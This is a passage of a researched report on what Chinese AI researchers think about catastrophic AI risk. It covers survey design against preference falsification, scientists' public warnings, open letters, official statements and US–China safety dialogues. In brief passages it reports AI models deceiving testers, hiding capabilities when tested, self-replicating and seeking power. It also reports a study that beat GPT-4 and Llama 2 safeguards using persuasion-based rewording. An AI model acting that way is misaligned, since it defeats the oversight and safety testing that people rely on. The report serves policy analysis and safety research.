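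### Chinese rules on foreign surveys

Rules that the National Bureau of Statistics issued in 2004 bar foreign organisations and individuals from conducting surveys in China directly. They have to use a Chinese agency licensed for foreign-related surveys. Each survey on social questions also needs official approval, and a survey on the dangers of AI would probably fall into this category. The rules also cover Chinese teams that take foreign money for a survey, run it jointly with a foreign partner or supply the results to one.

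The first page of an approved questionnaire must prominently show the approval number, the name of the approving authority and a statement that participation is voluntary. Respondents would therefore see, before reading the questions, that a government office had reviewed them. This could make some people more willing to take part but less candid.

It's less clear how the rules apply to a questionnaire that researchers in London or California email to people in China and host on servers abroad. AI Impacts and University College London have both used roughly this method. A foreign team would find it much harder to interview staff at Chinese companies or recruit people through Chinese universities. China's 2021 law on personal information adds conditions for sending personal data out of the country.

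### Measuring opinions that people hide

Preference falsification occurs when social or political pressure leads people to state views in public that they do not hold. Promising anonymity helps prevent this only if respondents believe the promise. Corvino and Li paid students through WeChat, whose accounts are tied to phone numbers that people in China must register under their real names. They also recorded internet addresses to exclude outsiders, a sensible precaution against fake responses. But verifying who is answering may make respondents feel less anonymous.

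A list experiment can measure how many people agree with a sensitive statement without asking anyone about it directly. The organisers give half the respondents, chosen at random, four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement. Respondents in the second group reveal their own view of it only if they agree with all five statements or with none.

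List experiments on political support in China have often given very different results from direct questions. *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, 2019) tested four common measures of support and found that direct questions overstated each by about 25 percentage points. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) found that more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50 and 70 per cent in list experiments.

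Other researchers doubt that fear explains the whole gap. Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang argued in *Making the List* (2023) that people tend to undercount when a list is longer, which makes agreement with the added statement look rarer than it is. After correcting for this, they found that respondents overstated their political trust much less. An opinion about AI is much less dangerous to hold than one about the Party, so any gap in a survey on AI would probably be smaller. These experiments are a good reason to test for falsification in such a survey, but they don't measure how much there would be.

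Randomised response, which the economist Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to conceal each person's opinion. Suppose the sensitive statement is "I think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that humans will permanently lose control to AI." Each respondent privately uses a random device to select either this statement, with probability *p*, or its opposite, and then answers whether the selected statement is true of them. The survey team sees only "yes" or "no", and doesn't know which statement the answer refers to.

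If π is the share of people who hold the view, the expected share of "yes" answers is λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (λ − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

With *p* = 0.7 and 42 per cent answering "yes", π is (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 0.30, so 30 per cent hold the view. Only half of those who say "yes" in this example hold the view, so a "yes" reveals little about the person who gave it.

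In an online survey, the random device should be something the survey team cannot see, since respondents may suspect the team of recording the result of a virtual coin toss on the screen. A team could tell people to answer the first statement if their mother was born between the 1st and the 21st of any month and the opposite statement otherwise, which gives a *p* of about 0.69. The last digit of a phone number would be a poor choice in China, where many people avoid numbers that contain a four.

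The drawback is a large loss of precision. The standard error of a direct question is √(π(1 − π)/*n*), where *n* is the number of respondents. For randomised response it is √(λ(1 − λ)/*n*) / (2*p* − 1). Here 2*p* − 1 is 0.4, so the division multiplies the error by 2.5. The table gives 95 per cent margins of error for a true share of 30 per cent. The list experiment figures assume that the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of one.

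| Method | 100 respondents | 1,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±9 points | ±3 points |
| Randomised response, *p* = 0.7 | ±24 points | ±8 points |
| List experiment | ±39 points | ±12 points |

Randomised response needs about seven times as many people as a direct question for the same precision. With 100 respondents in China, an estimate of 30 per cent would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from 6 to 54 per cent. A *p* closer to 0.5 would protect respondents better but widen that range.

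The method also depends on people following instructions that can seem odd. If one respondent in ten ignored the device and said "no" to be safe, the share of "yes" answers in the example would fall from 42 to about 38 per cent, and the estimate from 30 to under 20 per cent. AI researchers may trust the method more than the general public would, because they should find the arithmetic easy to check.

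### Hiding concern or professing it

People in China have some reason to hide their worries about AI, and people discussing censorship usually assume they would. The government treats AI as central to economic growth, so a researcher who said the technology might end in disaster could seem to be criticising national policy. People at companies also have to consider employers who want to launch products and regulators who approve those products.

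But pressure could also lead people to exaggerate their concern. Since Xi's July 2026 speech on safeguards against loss of control, researchers who privately dismiss the idea as science fiction have had a reason to sound worried. Logogram observes that prominent people in China sometimes repeat messages they have been told to promote. It also considers it plausible that some experts talk about AI safety largely to be counted among the world's far-sighted scientists, which is a social rather than political pressure. When the leadership has not settled on a position, though, experts have considerable freedom to say what they think.

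For most people, the safest answer is probably a moderate one, that the risk is real and the government can manage it with good rules. Someone who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent might report 10 per cent, and so might someone who thinks it is zero. The average could then be roughly right even though the survey greatly understated how much researchers disagree. The survey would miss the most worried people, and so undercount those who think an AI takeover is likely.

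The little evidence from China does not suggest strong pressure to profess fear of AI, at least before Xi's speech. Few of the students Corvino and Li polled in 2024 saw AI as a threat to humanity. They backed government regulation of AI by 85 per cent to 6. This matched official policy but may have been sincere, since American polls also found strong support for regulation, as high as 82 per cent in one case.

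A survey could test whether pressure leads researchers to hide or exaggerate their concern by asking some directly and others through randomised response. If more people in the randomised-response group think catastrophe likely, people are hiding concern when asked directly, and if fewer do, they are exaggerating it. Asking whether the chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent and above 30 per cent would show whether people with extreme views on either side are giving more moderate answers than they believe.

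### A survey that could answer the question

The most useful survey would contact fewer people than AI Impacts' did and put much more effort into getting a reply from each. It would cover researchers who work on general-purpose models in mainland China, whatever their nationality. The team could collect names from conference papers, Chinese-language journals and the contributor lists in companies' technical reports. Those lists would include many engineers who never attend a conference. The team could then draw 1,500 people at random, with fixed proportions from universities, state laboratories and companies.

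A Chinese university should run the survey with Chinese money. That would avoid most of the rules on foreign surveys and make it easier to reach company staff. The team should keep the individual answers in China and publish the questionnaire and overall results in Chinese. A foreign team could then ask researchers in its own country the same questions without a formal partnership. Zeng Yi's centre in Beijing has already polled scholars about strong AI and published the findings, so the subject is not off limits.

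If 60 per cent of the 1,500 replied, which would be ambitious, and 40 per cent of those reported a high risk, the true share would lie between 24 and 64 per cent. The team could narrow that range by phoning 100 of the 600 people who had not replied and offering them much more than $50. If 80 of them answered and 30 per cent of those reported a high risk, the range for the whole group would shrink to between about 34 and 42 per cent, plus several points of sampling error at each end, a reduction that sending more email invitations could not achieve.

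Of the 900 initial respondents, 300 could answer the main question directly and 600 through randomised response. Comparing the two groups would detect falsification of about 11 percentage points or more. That is enough to detect a gap as large as the one Robinson and Tannenberg measured for political support, but a gap of five points could be missed.

The main question should describe a permanent loss of human control by a fixed date, such as 2100, without using the word "takeover". Separate questions should cover human extinction, catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI, and what worries respondents most about AI.

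## What Chinese scientists say in public about catastrophic risk

Nobody has run a survey like that, so claims about what Chinese researchers fear mostly rest on speeches, essays and open letters. Several of China's most senior computer scientists have warned in public that AI could escape human control or threaten human survival, some of them years before Xi Jinping raised the subject. Others worry more about faults in systems already in use. Few well-known scientists seem to dismiss the danger outright, but the organisations that collect these statements mostly look for expressions of concern.

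### Warnings about loss of control

Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, warned in June 2025 that advanced models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. He also called for attention to "existential risks", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Deception would undermine most safety testing, because testers assume that a model behaves in use much as it did in the test. MIRI campaigns for international limits on advanced AI and compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so all its quotations support that view.

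Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has spoken most openly about extinction. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. In the long term, he worries that nobody has given a superintelligent system any practical reason to protect people, and that finding one could take decades. In a March 2024 interview, he said such a system would see humans the way humans see ants. He added that "many people believe" it would compete with humans for resources, so it is unclear whether he believes this himself. At a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said scientists had no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe.

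MIRI also lists Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, among those worried about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. But in the remark it quotes from the Sanders panel, he complains that international agreements on AI are too fragmented. A joint statement he signed in Shanghai in 2025 is better evidence of his view, because it warned that future systems might escape human control.

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, has also signed several warnings. He and Yao are founding members of a series of safety dialogues between Chinese and foreign scientists, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

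A more surprising warning came from Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. In April 2025 he lectured on AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials. Three months later he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was beginning to improve itself. He said that once it ran its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) notes that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier models. He also argued that companies and countries that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight. However, only one slide of his talk dealt with safety and governance.

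Legal and foreign-policy scholars also discuss the subject. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power, under strict conditions, to suspend development of particular high-risk systems. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, told an audience at Alibaba in 2025 that existential risk was more critical than AI's risks to national and military security. Both men refer to the warnings of AI scientists, so their essays and talks show how far those warnings have spread in China but are not independent technical judgements.

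### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote in 2015 that a machine "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than humanity, and that people could transcend their physical limits by merging with it. He admitted that he might be too hopeful. By 2023 he was calling AI "scary" because it learns almost everything and operates thousands of times faster than people. Logogram finds that his forecast for human-level AI has stayed at around 2045.

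Huang distinguishes sudden dangers from gradual ones. An atomic explosion alarms everyone immediately, whereas pollution from chemical fertilisers builds up for years before anyone can measure the damage. He considers the large volume of low-quality text from language models a gradual danger.

In March 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In a mid-2025 interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. But when the interviewer asked whether work on capabilities and safety conflicted, Huang answered that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp, and that the right response was to build stronger shields. His emphasis had moved from slowing AI to defending against it, though he didn't renounce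 the letter, and the two positions are compatible if a pause gives the people building defences time to catch up.

He has also called for investing as much in managing the risks as in development, but he doubted this would happen. His own institute has not invested equally in the two, and it has not published much safety research.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree rule

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, objects mainly to the imbalance between work on capabilities and work on safety. In July 2024 he proposed what he calls the 45-degree law, which holds that every gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety. The name refers to the line that progress would follow on a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other.

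The equation only works if safety and capability are measured in a common unit, which nobody has. A score for refusing dangerous requests can't be converted into a score for solving mathematical problems. Stretching either axis of the graph changes the angle of the line, so a developer could claim to be at 45 degrees by choosing convenient scales. The rule also doesn't specify whether a developer should slow capabilities or speed up safety research when safety falls behind.

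Zhou has since tried to make the idea more specific by proposing warning lines and red lines for dangerous abilities, and five levels of general AI with a safety standard for each. He thinks a system at the fourth level, which outperforms 99 per cent of human experts in many fields, should be able to reflect on and improve its own conduct. At the 2025 conference, an official from the state planning agency praised the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese contribution to frontier safety. The law may appeal to officials partly because it pairs safety with progress and doesn't require anyone to stop development.

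### Zhang Bo and present failures

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, has long stressed the faults of current systems. He describes a first generation of expert systems that followed hand-written rules and were too rigid, and a second generation of data-driven systems that are hard to explain, control or protect from small changes in their inputs. He wants a third generation that combines knowledge with data.

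He was already calling these faults an immediate worry before ChatGPT appeared. In a 2022 speech in Wuzhen, he said that researchers had expected to lose control of machines only when they approached human intelligence, but had lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He meant that nobody can reliably predict what a neural network will do, though people may still be able to switch it off. Most people who warn of catastrophe mean a more serious loss of control. He called deepfake fraud a serious present danger and dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons.

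Even so, Zhang takes long-term risks seriously. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops what he calls subjective consciousness, and has said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them in intelligence. He also sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. If he is right about that, Zhou's hope that safety and capability can always rise together is harder to sustain.

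### The less worried

Experts who put development first tend to discuss other issues rather than argue that catastrophe is impossible. In a World Internet Conference article (2026), an expert named Jiang says the priority is still to promote AI, within limits set by economic sense and public acceptance. She wants the public to have more say in AI's direction so that scientists alone do not drive it. An engineering academician in the same article recommends clear labels on AI-generated content.

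Company leaders have said more about AI safety lately, though in general terms. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the need for safety evaluation, according to Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS. Their companies appear to have other priorities. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for the Asia Society after the July 2026 conference, found loss of control largely absent from the concerns of Chinese laboratories. He reports that their staff define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Alibaba published a detailed account of its safety practices in April 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* found no discussion of catastrophic risk in it.

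The companies' silence suggests that Yao and Zeng are not typical of the people who build China's models. It is weak evidence that those people dismiss the risk, because companies have commercial reasons not to speculate about disaster. The professor who encountered widespread disbelief on Weibo about runaway self-improvement gave a similar impression that Yao and Zeng's views are not typical.

### Chinese signatories of open letters

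Four scientists account for most of the prominent Chinese signatures on the main open letters. Nobody appears to have published a full count, so the table gives minimum figures.

| Statement | What signatories endorsed | Prominent signatories in China |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin |
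| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | American support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI | None named in press reports |

The table lists six signatures from four people, so counting signatures would overstate how many scientists had spoken out.

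The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Yao and Zhang had signed the 2025 superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, counted almost 65,000 signatures within weeks. It lists a Peng Zhang among the company executives who signed, which is also the name of Zhipu's chief executive. If he is the signatory, the head of a leading Chinese developer has backed a ban on superintelligence.

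"Pacing the Frontier" is a letter from employees of the leading AI companies. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists their employers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One signatory is Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, who took his first degree at Tsinghua. A count of Chinese signatories would include him if it went by education but not if it went by employer. No count could be complete, because nearly a quarter of the people on the saved list are anonymous. The lack of known signatories from Chinese companies is also weak evidence of what their employees think, since few of them would consider petitioning the American government.

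A signature shows that someone was willing to be publicly associated with a text on a given date, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) mentions economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties as well as extinction, so a person could sign it mainly out of concern about jobs. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and at 60 per cent might both sign. People who didn't sign may have disagreed with the proposed remedy, feared their employer's reaction or never seen the letter.

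### Officials and state media

CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report. Its analysts judged each risk by its severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology, according to AI Safety in China. Loss of control of AGI scored very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity. Data leaks from chatbots, which are common but do much less damage, ranked higher, at medium priority.

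This is a ranking of what regulators should deal with now. A CAICT analyst could accept it and still think there was a 10 per cent chance of disaster by 2100. The framework also ranks a risk lower if the technology is immature, so dangers from future systems will tend to rank low, however severe they are. The report did, however, recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

Xi Jinping gave the subject much more political weight in his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. He called on all countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control at all times (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He described China's own efforts only as improving its laws and policies to make AI "safe, secure and controllable". He used the phrase "loss of control" once, near the end of a speech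 mostly about development and international cooperation. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known use of the term specifically about AI. He had raised similar worries in January, but about future technologies in general.

Specialists disagree about what Xi meant in the speech. Arcesati doubts that it shows concern about misaligned AI as safety researchers understand it, though she notes that Xi separated "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which could refer to flaws in the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders used to see the dangers of the most advanced models as distant because China's models lagged behind, and are changing their tone as those models catch up. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.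 In the same Asia Society report, Paul Triolo calls the reference to safety "groundbreaking", while Graylin says regulators still care mainly about political content and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress with them.

There has been some follow-up. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's main AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks.

That same month, Chinese officials and state media rejected a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for American laboratories to slow AI development. According to Trivium China, a consultancy, an article in *China Daily* called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". The *Global Times* questioned his motives, and a diplomatic statement ruled out a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration also rejected the idea, partly arguing that China would not slow down.

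Kendra Schaefer of Trivium argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. Her reading fits the evidence better than the view that China dismisses the danger. Around the same time, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that discussed existential risks from AI and hinted that American laboratories were hypocrites. A government can believe that AI might escape control and also suspect that a rival's proposal to slow down would preserve the rival's lead.

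### From speech to belief

Scientists in China had considerable freedom to discuss catastrophe before Xi's speech. In May 2026 a guest on ChinaTalk said that the leadership had opened AI safety for discussion but hadn't decided what it thought. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) gives some evidence of what people could say. Its author collected 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on superintelligence, including one by Amodei. Of the Chinese pieces, 85 per cent were neutral in tone, and only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, though it is central to all four essays. One financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Communist Party as a threat.

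The editors were evidently more nervous about discussing the Party than about discussing human extinction. The author thinks most of the cuts were self-censorship rather than official orders. The finding applies only partly to scientists, because a journalist who summarises an American's fears isn't expressing their own. But it suggests that human extinction was not a taboo subject. It also makes statements from before July 2026 better evidence of belief than later ones, because a scientist who warns of losing control today is repeating what the president has said.

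The wish to look far-sighted is a more plausible motive for insincerity. Logogram suggests that such insincerity is more likely when someone's interest is recent and shallow. By that standard, Huang, who has written about superhuman machines since 2015, and Zeng, who has argued the same case since at least 2023, are more convincing than Zheng, who gave the subject a single slide. But Zheng did describe a mechanism, and he had just addressed the Politburo, so he had less need than most to seek attention.

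Some of the speakers also have money or budgets at stake. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems. He therefore has a reason to stress deepfakes and fragile models, which customers will pay to guard against, but hardly any reason to warn about superintelligence. Zhou's laboratory gains prestige, and probably funding, when people consider safety important. *China Daily* made the same kind of argument about Amodei. A person can profit from a warning and still believe it, so the argument is equally limited in both cases.

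Another suspicion is that Chinese scientists say these things to reassure foreigners. Logogram answers that most of the statements by Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo come from Chinese-language sources. Many were speeches to entirely Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad. This is a good reply for those three, but a weaker one for Zeng, whose best-known remarks were to the UN and an American senator. A Chinese audience also doesn't guarantee sincerity, because it includes ministries and university presidents.

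Actions that require some sacrifice are more revealing than public statements. Huang signed a letter calling for a pause while he was a leading figure at an institute that trained large models. Zhou has put staff and computing power into one of China's largest safety programmes. Neither action shows how likely they think a catastrophe is, but both are hard to explain if their concern is only for show.

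### Why the statements give no proportion

Leading figures at Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have all publicly discussed the possibility that people will lose control of AI, some of them for years. This contradicts Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, who told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about AI's risks. The scientists' views probably matter more than one would expect from their numbers, because several of them advise officials, but how much more is uncertain. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy.

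These public statements don't show what share of Chinese researchers think a catastrophe is likely. Hardly any include a probability, and the speakers are mostly heads of institutions, not the doctoral students and engineers who make up most of the field. The number of speakers doesn't show the share either, because nobody knows how often worried researchers in China speak out, and collecting more quotations from famous professors wouldn't reveal it. Suppose China had 10,000 AI researchers and a dozen had warned of catastrophe in public. If one worried researcher in 100 speaks out, 1,200 are worried, or 12 per cent. If one in 500 does, 6,000 are worried, or 60 per cent.

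## Joint research and dialogue among scientists

Since 2023, scientists from China and the West have signed several joint texts on catastrophic AI risk. They seem to run far fewer experiments together, though nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety papers with both American and Chinese authors. In AI research generally, the number of papers with authors from both countries rose steeply for a decade, but more slowly than the two countries' total AI research.

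### Papers with American and Chinese authors

The Emerging Technology Observatory's tables of safety papers list countries one at a time, so they don't show how many papers researchers in the United States and China wrote together. The observatory's Country Activity Tracker covers collaboration, so someone could probably extract the figure from it.

Knight found in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* that 141 of the papers (2.7 per cent) involved both American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3 per cent) in 2024. He used an AI coding tool for the analysis, so the count may contain errors, and the change is too small to mean much. If the same proportion held for the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong count described earlier, roughly 60 to 70 of them would involve laboratories from both countries.

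American–Chinese papers on all AI topics quintupled after 2010 and reached 9,660 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022). The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) gives a total of more than 46,000 over a decade, the most for any pair of countries. Japanese government analysts found that joint papers across all sciences fell by 5 per cent in 2021, but the Emerging Technology Observatory reported that AI was an exception.

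These counts rose partly because both countries were publishing much more. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) allows for this by estimating how many papers each pair of countries would write together if they chose partners at random, given how much each collaborates overall. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But France accounted for 15 per cent of Tunisia's international papers and only 5 per cent of Italy's, so the raw counts understate the Tunisian tie. By this measure, American–Chinese collaboration fell further and further below the expected level between 2000 and 2021, even as the number of joint papers grew. China was also gaining many other partners, which raised the number of papers expected with the United States, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that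 scientists avoided each other.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) uses a simpler correction. In ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, the intensity of collaboration between countries A and B is

I = C / √(R_A × R_B),

where C is the number of joint papers, weighted by how many of the authors come from each country, and R is each country's total output. If two countries publish 1,000 and 4,000 papers and their joint papers count for 100, the intensity is 100/2,000, or 5 per cent. If both double their output and the joint total stays at 100, it falls to 2.5 per cent. Across 74 critical technologies, including AI, American–Chinese collaboration peaked in 2019 even without this correction. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter in the latest data.

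Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI papers and called 2017–2021 the peak of international collaboration and 2022–2025 a period of "strategic bifurcation". Zhang says American–Chinese collaboration peaked in 2019. That is hard to reconcile with the Stanford figures unless she means the share of papers that are joint, which can fall while the number of joint papers rises. The studies also use different databases, but they agree that the two countries now work together less than their size would suggest.

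Gallo and his co-authors found that Britain and Germany drew closer to the United States and away from China, while Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and Israel drew closer to both. Singapore, South Korea and India moved towards China and away from the United States. Europe's largest producers of AI research collaborated more than expected mainly with smaller neighbours, and had no especially strong ties with one another.

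Safety research may not follow these trends. Its leading figures in China and the West meet regularly and say they have a common interest, which should help collaboration. But work on frontier models often needs access that companies seldom give to foreign researchers. Co-authorship between any two groups can also depend on very few people. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 conference papers and found that 5 per cent of them supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between safety and ethics researchers. The study groups authors by field, not country, but adding their employers to the map would make it possible to measure cross-border ties in the same way.

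### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who speak for themselves, not their governments. Diplomats call this a Track 2 dialogue, while Track 1.5 dialogues also include officials. Concordia AI's May 2024 report *The State of AI Safety in China* counted eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of them mainly about frontier safety.

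The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, convenes the series, which has had five sessions according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell of Berkeley have been central to it from the start. Four of the sessions produced these statements:

| Session | Date | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|---|
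| Oxford | October 2023 | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety; registration of models above a certain capability |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Plans for AI emergencies; proof of safety from developers; funds for research on verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers; red lines that others can verify; research on systems that are safe by design |

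A session in London also ended with a declaration, which experts from Tsinghua University signed.

The Beijing statement is the most specific. It rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, that seek undue power, or that substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction. It also rules out systems that can carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about any of these dangers. Researchers can test for some of these abilities, as the Fudan team did for self-replication.

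A red line is of little use if nobody can tell whether a developer or country has crossed it, so the scientists in Venice asked for research into ways to check safety claims, including those made by other states. None of the statements is binding. The spending target from Oxford is the easiest to check, and no leading developer appears to have adopted it.

A separate American–Chinese dialogue on AI and national security has produced a glossary that defines terms in parallel for both sides. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the dialogue, and its members last updated the glossary in January 2026. China Focus calls the glossary a modest contribution, but it is useful because one Chinese word means both "safety" and "security".

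### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February, is the largest international collaboration on AI safety so far, according to the Carnegie Endowment. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, which gave technical feedback. The writers had full control over the content and made no policy recommendations, so governments did not endorse the findings by nominating panel members.

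The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Bengio and colleagues thank OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft for reviewing drafts, but they thank no company from mainland China. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are two of the 24 senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is the only member of the writing team listed with an Asian organisation.

The Chinese contribution to the text was therefore probably small. The report is better evidence that prominent Chinese scientists will put their names to a shared account of the risks than that Chinese researchers helped write one. The senior advisers include people who doubt the most alarming claims, so the account is not just the work of people who were already worried. One of these advisers, Thomas Dietterich, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey.

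### The Singapore Consensus

China has a much larger part in the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from an April 2025 meeting in Singapore. The first edition divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, updated the list after a second meeting in May 2026. It added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

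The new edition has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work for Chinese organisations: Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI. At least a dozen more contributors list employers in mainland China, including Alibaba, Huawei, Ant Group and CAICT. Pan Xudong of Fudan University also contributed. American contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. European contributors include researchers at Oxford and at Inria in France, and officials from the EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. No American government body appears on the list of contributors. All contributors took part as individuals.

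The group agreed on several priorities directly related to loss of control. One is to develop evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested and hides its capabilities. Another is to find ways to verify oversight that developers have handed to AI systems, since people may struggle to understand how one AI checks another. The contributors also want open-weight models tested before release to see how dangerous they become when deliberately retrained for harm. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

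A list of priorities is easier to agree on than a budget or a limit because it doesn't require anyone to do the research, and contributors can support the whole list while working on only one item. But the text is precise enough for a funding agency to use, and staff at Chinese companies agreed to language about control that their employers rarely use in public.

These projects involved several of the same people. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell took part in the dialogues, the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, and Casper, Mindermann and Ng worked on the report and the Consensus. Agreement among the three resulting documents is therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than agreement among three independent groups would be. The projects do show that these researchers have kept working together through several years of worsening relations between the two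 governments.

### Agreed texts and joint experiments

Joint experiments are usually harder to arrange than joint statements because they require shared code and data, access to the same models, and employers' approval, but some teams have run them. In 2024, researchers at Renmin University of China in Beijing worked with colleagues at Virginia Tech, Stanford and the University of California, Davis. They used 40 techniques of human persuasion to reword harmful requests, and got past the safeguards of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 92 per cent of the time within ten attempts. Researchers at Peking University and Stanford also worked together on the study of protein design models described earlier.

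Other cases are less clear. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a test for the misuse of AI in chemistry, but Microsoft's laboratory is in Beijing, so the work may have been international only in that an American company owns the laboratory. A professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University joined an international team that studied the risks of AI agents in science, mostly by describing the dangers and suggesting remedies.

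In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation, released two standards that set out tests for generative AI. Employees of Ant Group wrote most of one of them. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Tencent and other companies wrote or reviewed the standards, as did people from the American government's standards institute. One standard includes five tests for "excessive agency", meaning that a system does more than its users intended.

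Researchers also build on each other's work without meeting. Knight found that 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS used Meta's Llama models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory used British testing software for its risk assessment. Counts of co-authored papers don't include this exchange, which may be larger than formal collaboration and is much harder for governments to interrupt.

### What hinders joint work

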